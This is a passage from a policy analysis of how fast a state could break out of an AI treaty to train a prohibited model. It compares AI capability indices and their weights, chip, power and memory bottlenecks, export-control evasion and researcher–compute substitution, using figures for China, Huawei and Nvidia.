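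Unlike a bottleneck model, this method can rank a state joint first even when it is badly short of one input. State B from the earlier example has only a tenth of the chips it needs, but it beats State A on power, researchers and money, so it wins the comparison by 0.75 to 0.25. State B ties with State C, so B and C are joint first and A is last. The result would be the same if B had no chips at all, because the method doesn't account for how far behind a state is. It also produces only a ranking, which an analyst can't convert into a breakout time in months.

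### The Global AI Index

Tortoise's 2023 ranking covered 62 countries and used 111 indicators, grouped into seven parts. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) lists the weights. The last column below, calculated from those weights, shows how many points each part must gain to offset a ten-point loss on infrastructure.

| Part of the index | Weight in 2023 | Points needed to offset 10 lost on infrastructure |
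|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.26 | 4.2 |
| Commercial ventures | 0.24 | 4.6 |
| Talent | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| Development | 0.14 | 7.9 |
| Infrastructure | 0.11 | 10 |
| Operating environment | 0.06 | 18.3 |
| Government strategy | 0.04 | 27.5 |

Infrastructure covers electricity, internet access and supercomputing, so it includes two of the four breakout inputs, power and chips, but it has only about a ninth of the total weight. A country with 100 points on everything else and none on infrastructure would score 89, while its breakout time under the bottleneck rule would be infinite.

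In *On the Global AI Index Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh* (2020), the index's maker said that her team set the weights after consulting advisory boards and holding public discussions about how much each part contributes to building AI capacity. She named the number of researchers publishing in top journals and total investment in AI companies as indicators that strongly affect the ranking. Research and commercial ventures still had the two largest weights in 2023.

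The other basis for weights is data quality. Campello and colleagues and Upadhyay, in *Global AI Index in a Glance*, both report that Tortoise gave less weight to indicators for which many countries had missing figures. This is sensible in a general ranking, where a heavily weighted guess could badly distort the results. It could be dangerous in a breakout estimate, because a state that plans to cheat has good reason to hide its chips. If several states did so, this rule would reduce the weight given to chips.

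Later editions changed the coverage and the indicators. The 2024 edition extended the ranking to 83 countries (SecurityInformed, 2024) and used 122 indicators, including access to high-end chips for large-scale AI training. That indicator is much closer to what a breakout analyst needs than general supercomputing capacity. Tortoise published the 2025 edition with the British newspaper The Observer, whose latest edition covers 93 countries with 108 indicators, according to Taiwan News. The United States, China, Singapore and the United Kingdom still hold the first four places, while Canada has slipped from fifth in 2023 to eighth. Puerta Pereira cautions that changes in rank between editions reflect changes in method as well as new data, so Canada's fall does not necessarily mean that its AI capacity has declined.

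Saudi Arabia shows how compensation works. It rose from 31st to 14th in the 2024 edition, and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* quotes a Tortoise analyst who attributed the rise mainly to the government's pledge to invest $40 billion in AI. The country ranked 7th for commercial ventures, but EnterpriseAM lists it as 29th for infrastructure, 42nd for research and 60th for talent. The pledge may eventually bring in chips and researchers, but the country can't use it to train a model until it does.

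Unlike Saudi Arabia, Taiwan is strong in infrastructure. It ranks 7th in that category in the latest edition, but 33rd for talent and 16th overall. Chiou Chyou-huey, a Taiwanese official, said of talent, the commercial ecosystem and development, "These three weaknesses are the bottlenecks that prevent Taiwan from entering the top 10." That may well be true of Taiwan's AI industry. But a weighted sum, which Tortoise still used in 2024, has no bottlenecks, so Taiwan could also move up by improving its infrastructure score further, even if it lacked the people to use the new equipment.

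Other organisations get quite different results for the same countries. India, for example, comes third in Stanford's ranking and 17th in The Observer's. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China published its own index in July 2026, covering 46 countries with 41 indicators. According to Liu (刘, 2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, the United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49. Aigazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete* gives Stanford's 2025 scores as 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China. China's score is therefore 77 per cent of the American score in the Chinese index and 47 per cent in Stanford's. Neither percentage measures how fast China could train a prohibited model.

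The Chinese index also shows how a total can conceal opposite changes in its components. The American lead over China narrowed from 22.02 points in 2023 to 17.95 in 2025. China gained more than ten points on the United States on each of several indicators, including data centres, patents per head and the number of influential models. But in the same report, Liu quotes a researcher at the institute as saying that China still has less AI computing capacity and that the gap in venture investment has widened.

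### What happens when the weights change

Campello and colleagues tested how much the 2023 ranking depends on Tortoise's choice of weights. They kept Tortoise's seven parts and its data for the 62 countries, but repeatedly drew random weights and re-ranked the countries. They then combined the results into one ranking, placing one country above another if it scored higher in more than half of the draws.

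They did this twice, first allowing any weights and then keeping Tortoise's order of importance, so that research always had the largest weight and government strategy the smallest. The table shows the results for the published top ten under the weighted sum.

| Country | Published rank | Any random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
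| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | below 10 | 6 |
| Finland | 10 | 8 | below 10 |

The United States and China stay first and second in both tests, while South Korea can rank fourth or ninth. The United Kingdom falls from fourth to seventh only in the test that allows any weights. The weights drawn in that test average one seventh for each part, which is less than Tortoise gives research and commercial ventures and more than three times what it gives government strategy. The United Kingdom's fourth place therefore seems to depend on Tortoise's view of which parts matter most, but not on the exact weights.

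Changing the weights by just 0.01, a difference probably too small for anyone to judge reliably, can reorder countries whose scores are close. Canada and South Korea swapped places when the researchers raised the weight on infrastructure from 0.11 to 0.12 and lowered the weight on operating environment from 0.06 to 0.05.

To compare whole rankings, Campello and colleagues used the Kendall distance, which is the share of all pairs of countries that two rankings place in opposite order. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if one is the reverse of the other. The rankings from unrestricted random weights were about 0.3 from the published one, so they reversed roughly 570 of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 countries. When the weights followed Tortoise's order of importance, the distances were between 0.2 and 0.31.

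The researchers conclude that their combined rankings are more robust than Tortoise's published ranking because they are closer to the rankings from individual draws. With unrestricted weights, the median distance was about 0.1, compared with 0.25 for Tortoise's. But they built the combined rankings from those same draws, so some advantage was guaranteed. The tests are better evidence that Tortoise's middle ranks are fragile than that the new ones are correct.

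### Overlapping indicators and complementary inputs

Campello and colleagues also replaced the weighted sum with the Choquet integral, a formula that can account for interactions between parts of an index. They used it to deal with overlap between those parts, not to test whether a country's strengths make up for its weaknesses.

In the version they used, each pair of parts has an interaction number, I, between −1 and 1. For an index with only two parts, the formula is:

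score = (w₁ − |I|/2) × x₁ + (w₂ − |I|/2) × x₂ + |I| × (the lower score if I is positive, the higher score if I is negative)

Suppose a country scores 20 for chips and 80 for researchers, with equal weights. If I is 0, the result is the ordinary weighted sum, 50. With an I of 0.4, the lower score counts for more and the result falls to 38. With an I of 1, the result is 20, the same as under the bottleneck rule. A negative I makes the higher score count for more, so an I of −0.4 raises the result to 62.

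The Choquet integral can therefore represent anything from a bottleneck to a rule by which only the highest score counts, depending on how the analyst sets I. Campello and colleagues set it from the correlation between each pair of parts across the 62 countries, with the sign reversed. Research and commercial scores have the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.86. The two parts may be measuring much the same thing, in which case a plain sum would count it twice.

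All 21 pairs are positively correlated, so every interaction number was negative or zero. The procedure moved the formula away from the bottleneck rule for some pairs and towards it for none, which was almost inevitable with these data.

Correlation can't show whether two inputs are complements, because it measures whether countries tend to have both, not whether they need both. The numbers of tyres and steering wheels in car factories have a correlation close to 1, but extra steering wheels can't replace a missing tyre. Complementary inputs may be especially likely to be highly correlated, because a country that buys chips has a reason to recruit people who can use them. Campello and colleagues' method would then treat the pair as redundant and give extra credit to the higher score.

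The results are still useful as a check on double counting. The researchers kept Tortoise's weights and tried two ways of turning correlations into interaction numbers, which gave rankings at distances of 0.21 and 0.29 from the published one. The first method used very small interactions, at most 0.03 in size. In the top ten it only swapped Canada with South Korea and Israel with Germany, so nearly all of its reordering must involve lower-ranked countries.

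An analyst needs data on what countries or companies produced with different combinations of chips and researchers to find out whether the two are complements. Index makers have no such output to compare their scores with. They can improve the data and consult more experts, but they can't test whether 0.11 was the right weight for infrastructure.

### Earlier indices of nuclear capability

Political scientists built similar indices for nuclear weapons. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, measured a state's latent capacity to build a bomb by adding up seven components. Three were uranium deposits, electricity generation and the production of nitric acid, which is used to process nuclear material. The other four were expertise in metallurgy, chemical engineering, nuclear science and engineering, and electronics and explosives.

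A state that lacks only uranium gets the same score of 6 out of 7 as one that lacks only nuclear scientists. Centrifuges are not among the components, although the breakout calculation for Iran depended almost entirely on them. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, criticised measures of this kind in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010). He argued that broad industrial capacity is a poor guide to how close a state is to a bomb, and that the ability to enrich uranium or separate plutonium matters much more.

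Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, proposed replacing equal weights with item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. The model treats a state's nuclear proficiency as a hidden quantity, like a pupil's ability, and each capability as an exam question. It estimates how hard each capability is to acquire and how well it separates more proficient states from less proficient ones. A capability that only advanced states have is then stronger evidence of proficiency than one that almost every industrial country has.

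With item response theory, experts no longer choose the weights, but the index still isn't a bottleneck model. The common two-parameter version estimates ability only from a weighted sum of the answers, so strong answers can still make up for weak ones. The weights also come from which capabilities states tend to have together, which is the same limitation as the correlations in the AI index. A capability that does little to separate advanced states from the rest gets a low weight, even though a bomb may be impossible without it.

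### Capability over the long run

Jo and Gartzke had good reason to use a broad index, though, because they wanted to explain which states had sought and acquired nuclear weapons over several decades. A state that starts without an enrichment plant can build one in that time. Its industry and engineers are a reasonable guide to whether it could, while a centrifuge count is of little use for a country that has not yet begun.

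The same defence applies to AI indices. Over ten years, a rich state with good universities can buy chips, build power stations and train researchers, so a high score for education or investment may predict its future inputs better than its current stock of chips does. Puerta Pereira describes these indices as tools for governments that want to compare their policies or find weaknesses. Few of those governments are trying to estimate how soon a rival could finish a training run.

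Indices are also practical because they use mostly public data and cover dozens of countries for which nobody has counted chips or experienced researchers. Negotiators could start with an index when deciding which states an agreement must include, particularly since the top two places do not depend on the weights. They should be more careful about leaving out a country because it ranks 20th, since a state with a low average can still have enough of all four inputs for one large project.

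## Whether chips, power and money can replace one another

Engineers know how much arithmetic an AI chip does, how much electricity it draws and roughly what it costs. Analysts can therefore calculate the chips, power and money a training run requires and check how far one can make up for another, without guessing a value of σ or borrowing weights from an index.

### A reference project

Take a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that has to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If an H100 can do 10^15 operations a second and the project achieves 35 per cent of that speed, each chip does about 3.02 × 10^21 operations in the time available. The project then needs:

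5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 3.02 × 10^21 FLOP per chip ≈ 165,000 H100e

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, these chips draw about 230 megawatts.

The 5 × 10^26 FLOP figure is an assumption, since companies rarely publish the size of their largest runs. It is half of the 10^27 FLOP in the earlier examples and 500 times the limit in the draft treaty. The chip requirement is proportional to this figure.

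The chip's speed is better established, at least for the 16-bit format. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, uses the same 10^15 operations per second in an analysis of how long AI projects take to set up. An H100 does about twice as many operations in an 8-bit format, so a project that could train entirely in that format, at the same share of full speed, would need only 83,000 chips. That share, 35 per cent, is less certain. Epoch assumes 30 per cent, which raises the requirement to 193,000 H100e, while the 40 per cent used earlier lowers it to 145,000.

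The 1.4-kilowatt figure is for H100s, and newer chips need less power for the same work. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, report that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of capacity. Each GB200 does the work of about two and a half H100s, so the site has a little over 0.8 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, the reference project would need only about 135 megawatts.

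None of this includes the experiments before the run, in which researchers test designs and data on smaller models. If the experiments used as much compute as the run itself, the project would need either 330,000 H100e or 200 days. Epoch expects that companies can enlarge their training runs for another year or two by moving compute from other uses, which implies that the final run uses only part of their compute.

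### Chips and their power

Chips and power follow the bottleneck rule closely:

usable H100e = min(H100e owned, power delivered ÷ power per H100e)

A state with 165,000 H100s and only 115 megawatts can run half of them, and its training run takes 200 days. Buying more H100s would not shorten the run. The ratio of chips to power isn't completely fixed, because operators can run chips below full power and lose proportionally less speed than they save in electricity. That might stretch a limited power supply somewhat, but it can't replace the missing power.

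However, power per H100e depends on the chip. With 230 megawatts, a state could run 165,000 H100s or enough GB200s to equal more than 280,000. A state with a small power supply can therefore get more computing from it if it has access to the latest chips. China mostly has to use less advanced chips, which need more power per H100e, but it has plenty of electricity.

### The parts of a chip

AI chips also have fixed proportions inside them. Logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data. Joining the two on a base layer of dense wiring is a difficult manufacturing step of its own, which engineers call packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so a manufacturer's output is:

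chips = min(logic dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packaging capacity)

With two million dies, two million stacks and enough packaging capacity, the manufacturer can finish 250,000 chips, with 1.5 million dies left over.

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has a shortage of this kind. Epoch AI identifies HBM as the main constraint on Huawei's production, which it estimates at 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million H100e for Nvidia. It estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before American export controls took effect in December 2024 or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

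Chinese companies are only beginning to replace it. The memory maker CXMT has started to produce HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Epoch's figure of 240,000 may therefore be somewhat high.

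The supply of logic dies is limited too. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that the limited advanced capacity of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, constrains Chinese AI chips more immediately than the ability to design them. Published estimates of China's advanced capacity differ widely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calculates that 20,000 a month or fewer would be enough for millions of Huawei dies. TrendForce (2026) cites a report in the newspaper Nikkei that puts the whole country's output below 20,000. On SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei runs out of memory long before it runs out of dies. Dies could run out first if Nikkei is right, because phone processors and other companies' AI chips compete for the same wafers.

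The number of usable dies also depends on yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, then:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Huawei reduced its logic dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres between its 2025 and 2026 chips, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. At an illustrative 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 14 per cent of the larger dies would work and 30 per cent of the smaller ones, so the same wafer would provide more than twice as much working silicon with the smaller dies.

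TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* predicts that SMIC's newest process will have yields too low to be viable for large data-centre chips. But Huawei makes its current chip, the Ascend 950PR, with that process. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports a target of about 750,000 of them this year, even though SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Low yields make each chip more expensive and use up wafers faster. A company might give up on a process for that reason, but a government that wanted the chips for a breakout could pay the extra cost.

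The binding part is likely to change over time. Epoch breaks down the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory

The gap is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200, for 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, for 2028. As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of Huawei's individual chips becomes almost as large a part of the gap. An analyst who estimated a 2029 breakout from the 2026 memory shortage would probably be using the wrong bottleneck.

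### More time for fewer chips

A state that is short of chips can train for longer. The reference project takes about 16.5 million H100e-days, which could come from 165,000 chips running for 100 days, 82,500 for 200 days or 30,000 for a year and a half. The bottleneck model accounts for this trade-off between chips and time because it converts low output into a longer breakout time.

A state facing a long training run can sometimes finish sooner by waiting and starting later with better methods. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites research that the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months. At that rate, each month of waiting shortens the eventual run by between 8 and 9 per cent. This saves about one month on an 11.5-month run, which only offsets the wait, and more than a month on any longer run.

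A state with 15,000 H100e, for example, would need about 36 months to complete the reference project if it started immediately. If it waited 13 months, it could train an equivalent model in under 12 more months and finish in about 25 months total. The bottleneck rule, applied to a fixed number of FLOP, would overstate the state's breakout time by almost a year.

Better methods can make up for limited compute only if someone develops them and the state obtains them. Much of the past improvement came from companies that ran large numbers of experiments, which an agreement might restrict. How much a state's own researchers could achieve without the compute for such experiments has to be estimated separately.

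### More power for weaker chips

Epoch estimates that Huawei's best AI chip does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips across 16 racks, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a new system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due to connect 8,192. The reference project would need about 330,000 of these chips, or about 40 SuperPoDs.

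Using weaker chips takes more electricity, partly because connecting them requires extra switches and optical equipment. If a Chinese system needed two and a half times as much power as an H100 system for the same arithmetic, the reference project would draw about 580 megawatts instead of 230. A state with spare power could supply this, so electricity can make up for the poor quality of its chips but not for a shortage of them.

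The larger number of chips doesn't fully make up for their weakness. Nvidia's rack lets every chip communicate with every other at full speed, while data in a SuperPoD passes through shared links that can become congested. Software is another difficulty. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia. A total in H100e doesn't account for these problems, so it probably overstates how much training a state could do with Huawei chips.

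Memory quality can also be traded for quantity of chips. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which Epoch believes use a cheaper type of memory instead of HBM. The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT, which uses HBM, but it moves only 1.6 terabytes of data a second instead of 4. That is enough for the first stage of answering a user's request, when the model processes the whole prompt at once. Tom's Hardware describes the 950PR as weaker in training, and Huawei intends the 950DT for that work. Without the 950PRs, Huawei's 2026 total falls from 880,000 H100e to roughly 500,000, which is still three times what the reference project requires.

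### Buying chips, and being unable to buy them

On an open market, a state with enough money can make up for a shortage of chips by buying more. The chips for the reference project would cost about $2.6 billion, using Epoch's rough price of $40,000 for an Nvidia B300 and counting each B300 as two and a half H100s. Many governments could afford that, though it excludes the cost of the data centre.

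The delay depends on how much the buyer wants. Epoch's analysis of lead times, mostly based on American companies, identifies the main obstacle at each level of total spending on compute:

| Total spending on compute | Main obstacle | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 |
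| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 |

A state can buy chips quickly only if somebody else has already made them and a data centre is ready to house them. At the largest scale, the state must also pay to build chip factories, which takes longer than the period most breakout estimates cover.

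Export controls limit the exchange of money for chips much earlier. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "Money has never been the problem for us"; Liang said the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

A buyer limited to Huawei pays far more, if it can get the chips at all. Because of the memory shortage, Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. The reference project would need 330,000 of these chips, slightly more than Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. They would cost at least $12 billion, almost five times as much as the Nvidia equivalent. A richer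 buyer could outbid other customers for them, but it could not increase the supply of HBM that year.

Some chips get past export controls, and money helps buyers find ways to obtain them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Even the lowest figure exceeds what the reference project needs. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026, through routes including university purchases and shipments via South-East Asia.

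Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's supply of AI compute and smuggling for another fifth. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close off remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying covered chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give a Chinese company more than a certain amount of computing capacity. The rule applies worldwide, and linked data centres count together towards that limit.

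The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With that many chips, the reference project would take 60 years. A company could still try to rent below the threshold from many unconnected data centres, or through intermediaries that hide the customer's identity. Hindustan Times quotes a consultant who thinks middlemen may be able to lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

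The buyer's government can restrict the exchange of money for chips too. China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which the United States allows, to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. Many H200s are reportedly stored in Hong Kong. In a breakout, China could release them by changing its policy, without buying anything.

Money can replace chips much better over four years than over one, because it can pay for domestic production, though the returns have been slow. Egan puts the capital of China's state semiconductor fund at close to $100 billion. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, but that share could rise simply because imports fall. Epoch's estimate for 2028 is about a million H100e from Huawei using only Chinese HBM, and an optimistic calculation for 2030 gives 12 to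 18 million.

### Installed chips and new ones

A state that breaks out with chips it is already running can switch them from serving customers to training. Those chips already have electricity, so the state needs no new power station. If enough of them are in one place, the reference project takes 100 days.

A state that has to build a data centre first takes much longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data centre takes about 24 months from approval to its first running chips. They put the United Arab Emirates at 22 months and most of the other countries they studied at two to three years. With a 24-month wait and the same 100 days of training, the project takes more than 27 months. Buying the chips takes perhaps six months, which doesn't delay the project because the data centre takes longer to build. Companies therefore usually have the chips delivered at the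 end of construction.

The Carnegie team built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, not including China, and found that time to power mattered more than any other factor outside the company's control. These are their results for the United States:

| Change | Loss over the data centre's life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
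| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| On-site gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

A company that can avoid even a three-month wait for the grid should be willing to pay double for its own turbines. Money can therefore replace a grid connection to some extent, as long as turbines are available. A weighted index that measured a country's power supply by its electricity price would miss most of this effect, since a low price is little help to a data centre that is still waiting for a connection.

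The dollar figures come mainly from lost revenue, which would matter little to a government that wants a prohibited model. The construction times are more useful for a breakout estimate, but they are averages for commercial projects, and a determined state could beat them. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days.

Two kinds of existing chips don't come with usable power. The first is chips in storage, such as the H200s in Hong Kong or any that a state has smuggled and hidden. The second is chips spread over many small sites. If a state had 165,000 H100s in 50 data centres, each site would have about 3,300 chips and less than 5 megawatts, but the national total would be the same as if all the chips were at one site. The state could try to train across all 50, which is difficult because the connections between them are slow, or move the chips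 to one site, which would then need 230 megawatts.

### Compute or electricity

The policy paper *2028* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, argues that compute is decisive. It accepts that talent, data and better algorithms matter, but calls each of them "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient", which is the bottleneck rule in words. It grants that China has excellent researchers and abundant cheap energy, but argues that the country will still fall behind because Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

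Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But executives in China have told investors much the same, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. According to Hindustan Times, Tencent's president said that the training of its models would slow down, and Alibaba's chief executive warned that its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years.

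Feith, of the Hudson Institute, also considers compute decisive and cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. If each B300 again counts as two and a half H100s, that is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch's estimate of 880,000. At the low end, Huawei's output for the whole year would fall just short of what the reference project needs.

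The view that electricity is the main constraint rests mostly on American evidence. The United States had around three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Its companies can buy as many advanced chips as they can afford and Nvidia can deliver, but they have to wait for permits and grid connections. Egan, who regards compute as decisive in the competition with China, also warns that the United States could lose its lead because of energy and permitting problems.

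These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different countries. At a Washington event reported in UA.News' *Конгресмен Гаймс назвав чипові обмеження важелем США проти Китаю*, Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, said that the United States has trouble connecting data centres to the grid and powering them, while China lacks chips. This is consistent with the bottleneck rule, because each state has its own smallest ratio.

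A third view is that chip controls matter less and less. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a 123 per cent rise in SMIC's profit in the third quarter of 2026. This is weak evidence, because a chipmaker's profit can also rise when a shortage pushes up prices.

A breakout estimate is meant to show whether a state can finish one particular model. Most people who call compute decisive are asking who will lead in AI, and Nvidia's output is the natural comparison for that question. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That gives China an input ratio of about 17 for the reference project. If foreign data centres cut China off and it lost a quarter of the total, the ratio would still be about 13. These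 chips are spread among many companies, and some are hard to use for training, but China would need to gather only a small fraction of them.

At the same speed and utilisation, all 2.8 million of China's H100e would reach about 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10^28 FLOP in that time would need 3.3 million H100e and 4.6 gigawatts, so chips would be a bottleneck for China even if all 2.8 million were available. Whether compute limits a Chinese breakout therefore depends largely on the FLOP threshold an agreement sets.

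## Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

Researchers in a training project carry out the training run with methods they already know and look for methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Extra researchers can make up for missing chips mainly by finding these new methods, and estimates of how easily they can do so range from hardly at all to very easily.

### Running a known method

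Suppose a state has 16,500 H100e, a tenth of what the reference project requires, and twice as many researchers as required. With known methods, its training run takes 1,000 days instead of 100. The extra researchers can shorten this somewhat by using the chips more efficiently. If they raise the chips' speed from 35 to 45 per cent of the maximum, the run takes 778 days. Even at 100 per cent, which no real project reaches, it would take 350 days.

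*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of improvement as having a low ceiling. Software that already runs at half the possible speed can only get twice as fast, whereas the efficiency of some other algorithms has improved by orders of magnitude. A σ close to zero is therefore a reasonable assumption for running a known method.

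Better methods help make up for missing compute only if the agreement defines the prohibited model by what it can do, because a FLOP threshold stays the same however good the methods are.

### Looking for a better method

Waiting for better methods can shorten a breakout, but the state may have to develop those methods itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, has grown. They run from 1.5 to 10 times a year, with a tripling in the middle. If the state's research goes as fast as that, and it spends t years on research before it starts training, then:

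breakout time in days = 365t + 1,000 ÷ 3^t

The best choice of t is about one year. The training run then takes 333 days, for a breakout time of 23 months. If research goes at half that speed, the fastest plan is nine months of research and 22 of training, or 31 months in total. Below about a third of full speed, research saves less time than it takes, so the state finishes soonest by starting training immediately, which takes 33 months. This calculation assumes that progress is proportional to research output and that better methods do not get harder to find.

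How fast the research can go with a tenth of the chips depends on σ, because researchers test their ideas by training experimental models. Whitfill and Wu give arguments for both sides. More researchers could make up for fewer experiments by designing them more carefully or running them on a smaller scale, but they eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of compute.

### Estimates from four AI companies

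Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The size of this response gives σ:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If the company responds by doubling its compute per employee, σ is 1. If it quadruples that ratio, σ is 2, and if it keeps that ratio the same, σ is 0.

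The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The paper reports 27 observations, one per company per year, but the periods it lists add up to 25. The main estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and researchers appear to be good substitutes.

A second version of the model replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models:

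near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x is at least 1 and reflects how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

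For the state with a tenth of the compute and twice the researchers, equal weights and a σ of 2.58 give a research speed of 0.82 and a breakout time of 25 months. A σ of zero gives a speed of 0.1 and a breakout time of 33 months. The breakout times are fairly close because the state can train for longer. With a hundredth of the compute, longer training isn't practical, and breakout takes about 5 years with a σ of 2.58 and about 27 years with a σ of zero.

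### Cheap compute and expensive experiments

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Wages fell as a share of their spending, as happens when a company replaces an expensive input with a cheaper one. The first version therefore gives a high σ.

The largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run becomes four times bigger, an experiment the size of the largest run costs twice as much as before. Whitfill and Wu found that the price of near-frontier experiments rose faster than wages. Companies were therefore spending a growing share of their money on an input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests they couldn't easily do without it.

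Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but adding training compute to the equation changes the estimate of σ from 2.58 to −0.10, which should not happen if the first version described research correctly.

The weakest part of the data is research compute, because the companies don't publish it. Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in the second version, constant. They acknowledge that the second version's estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

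With a constant ratio, the second version in effect tests whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages were high relative to the price of compute. They didn't, but the headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Training compute is on both sides of the equation, which makes it less impressive that the equation explains 98 per cent of the variation in compute per employee.

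The ratio may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. That would make research compute about nine times training compute, not a third of it, though the two sources may define research differently. An error of the same proportion in every year would not affect σ, because the constant in the equation would absorb it, but a ratio that changed over the decade would affect both estimates.

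Whitfill and Wu also repeated the calculation with different samples and methods:

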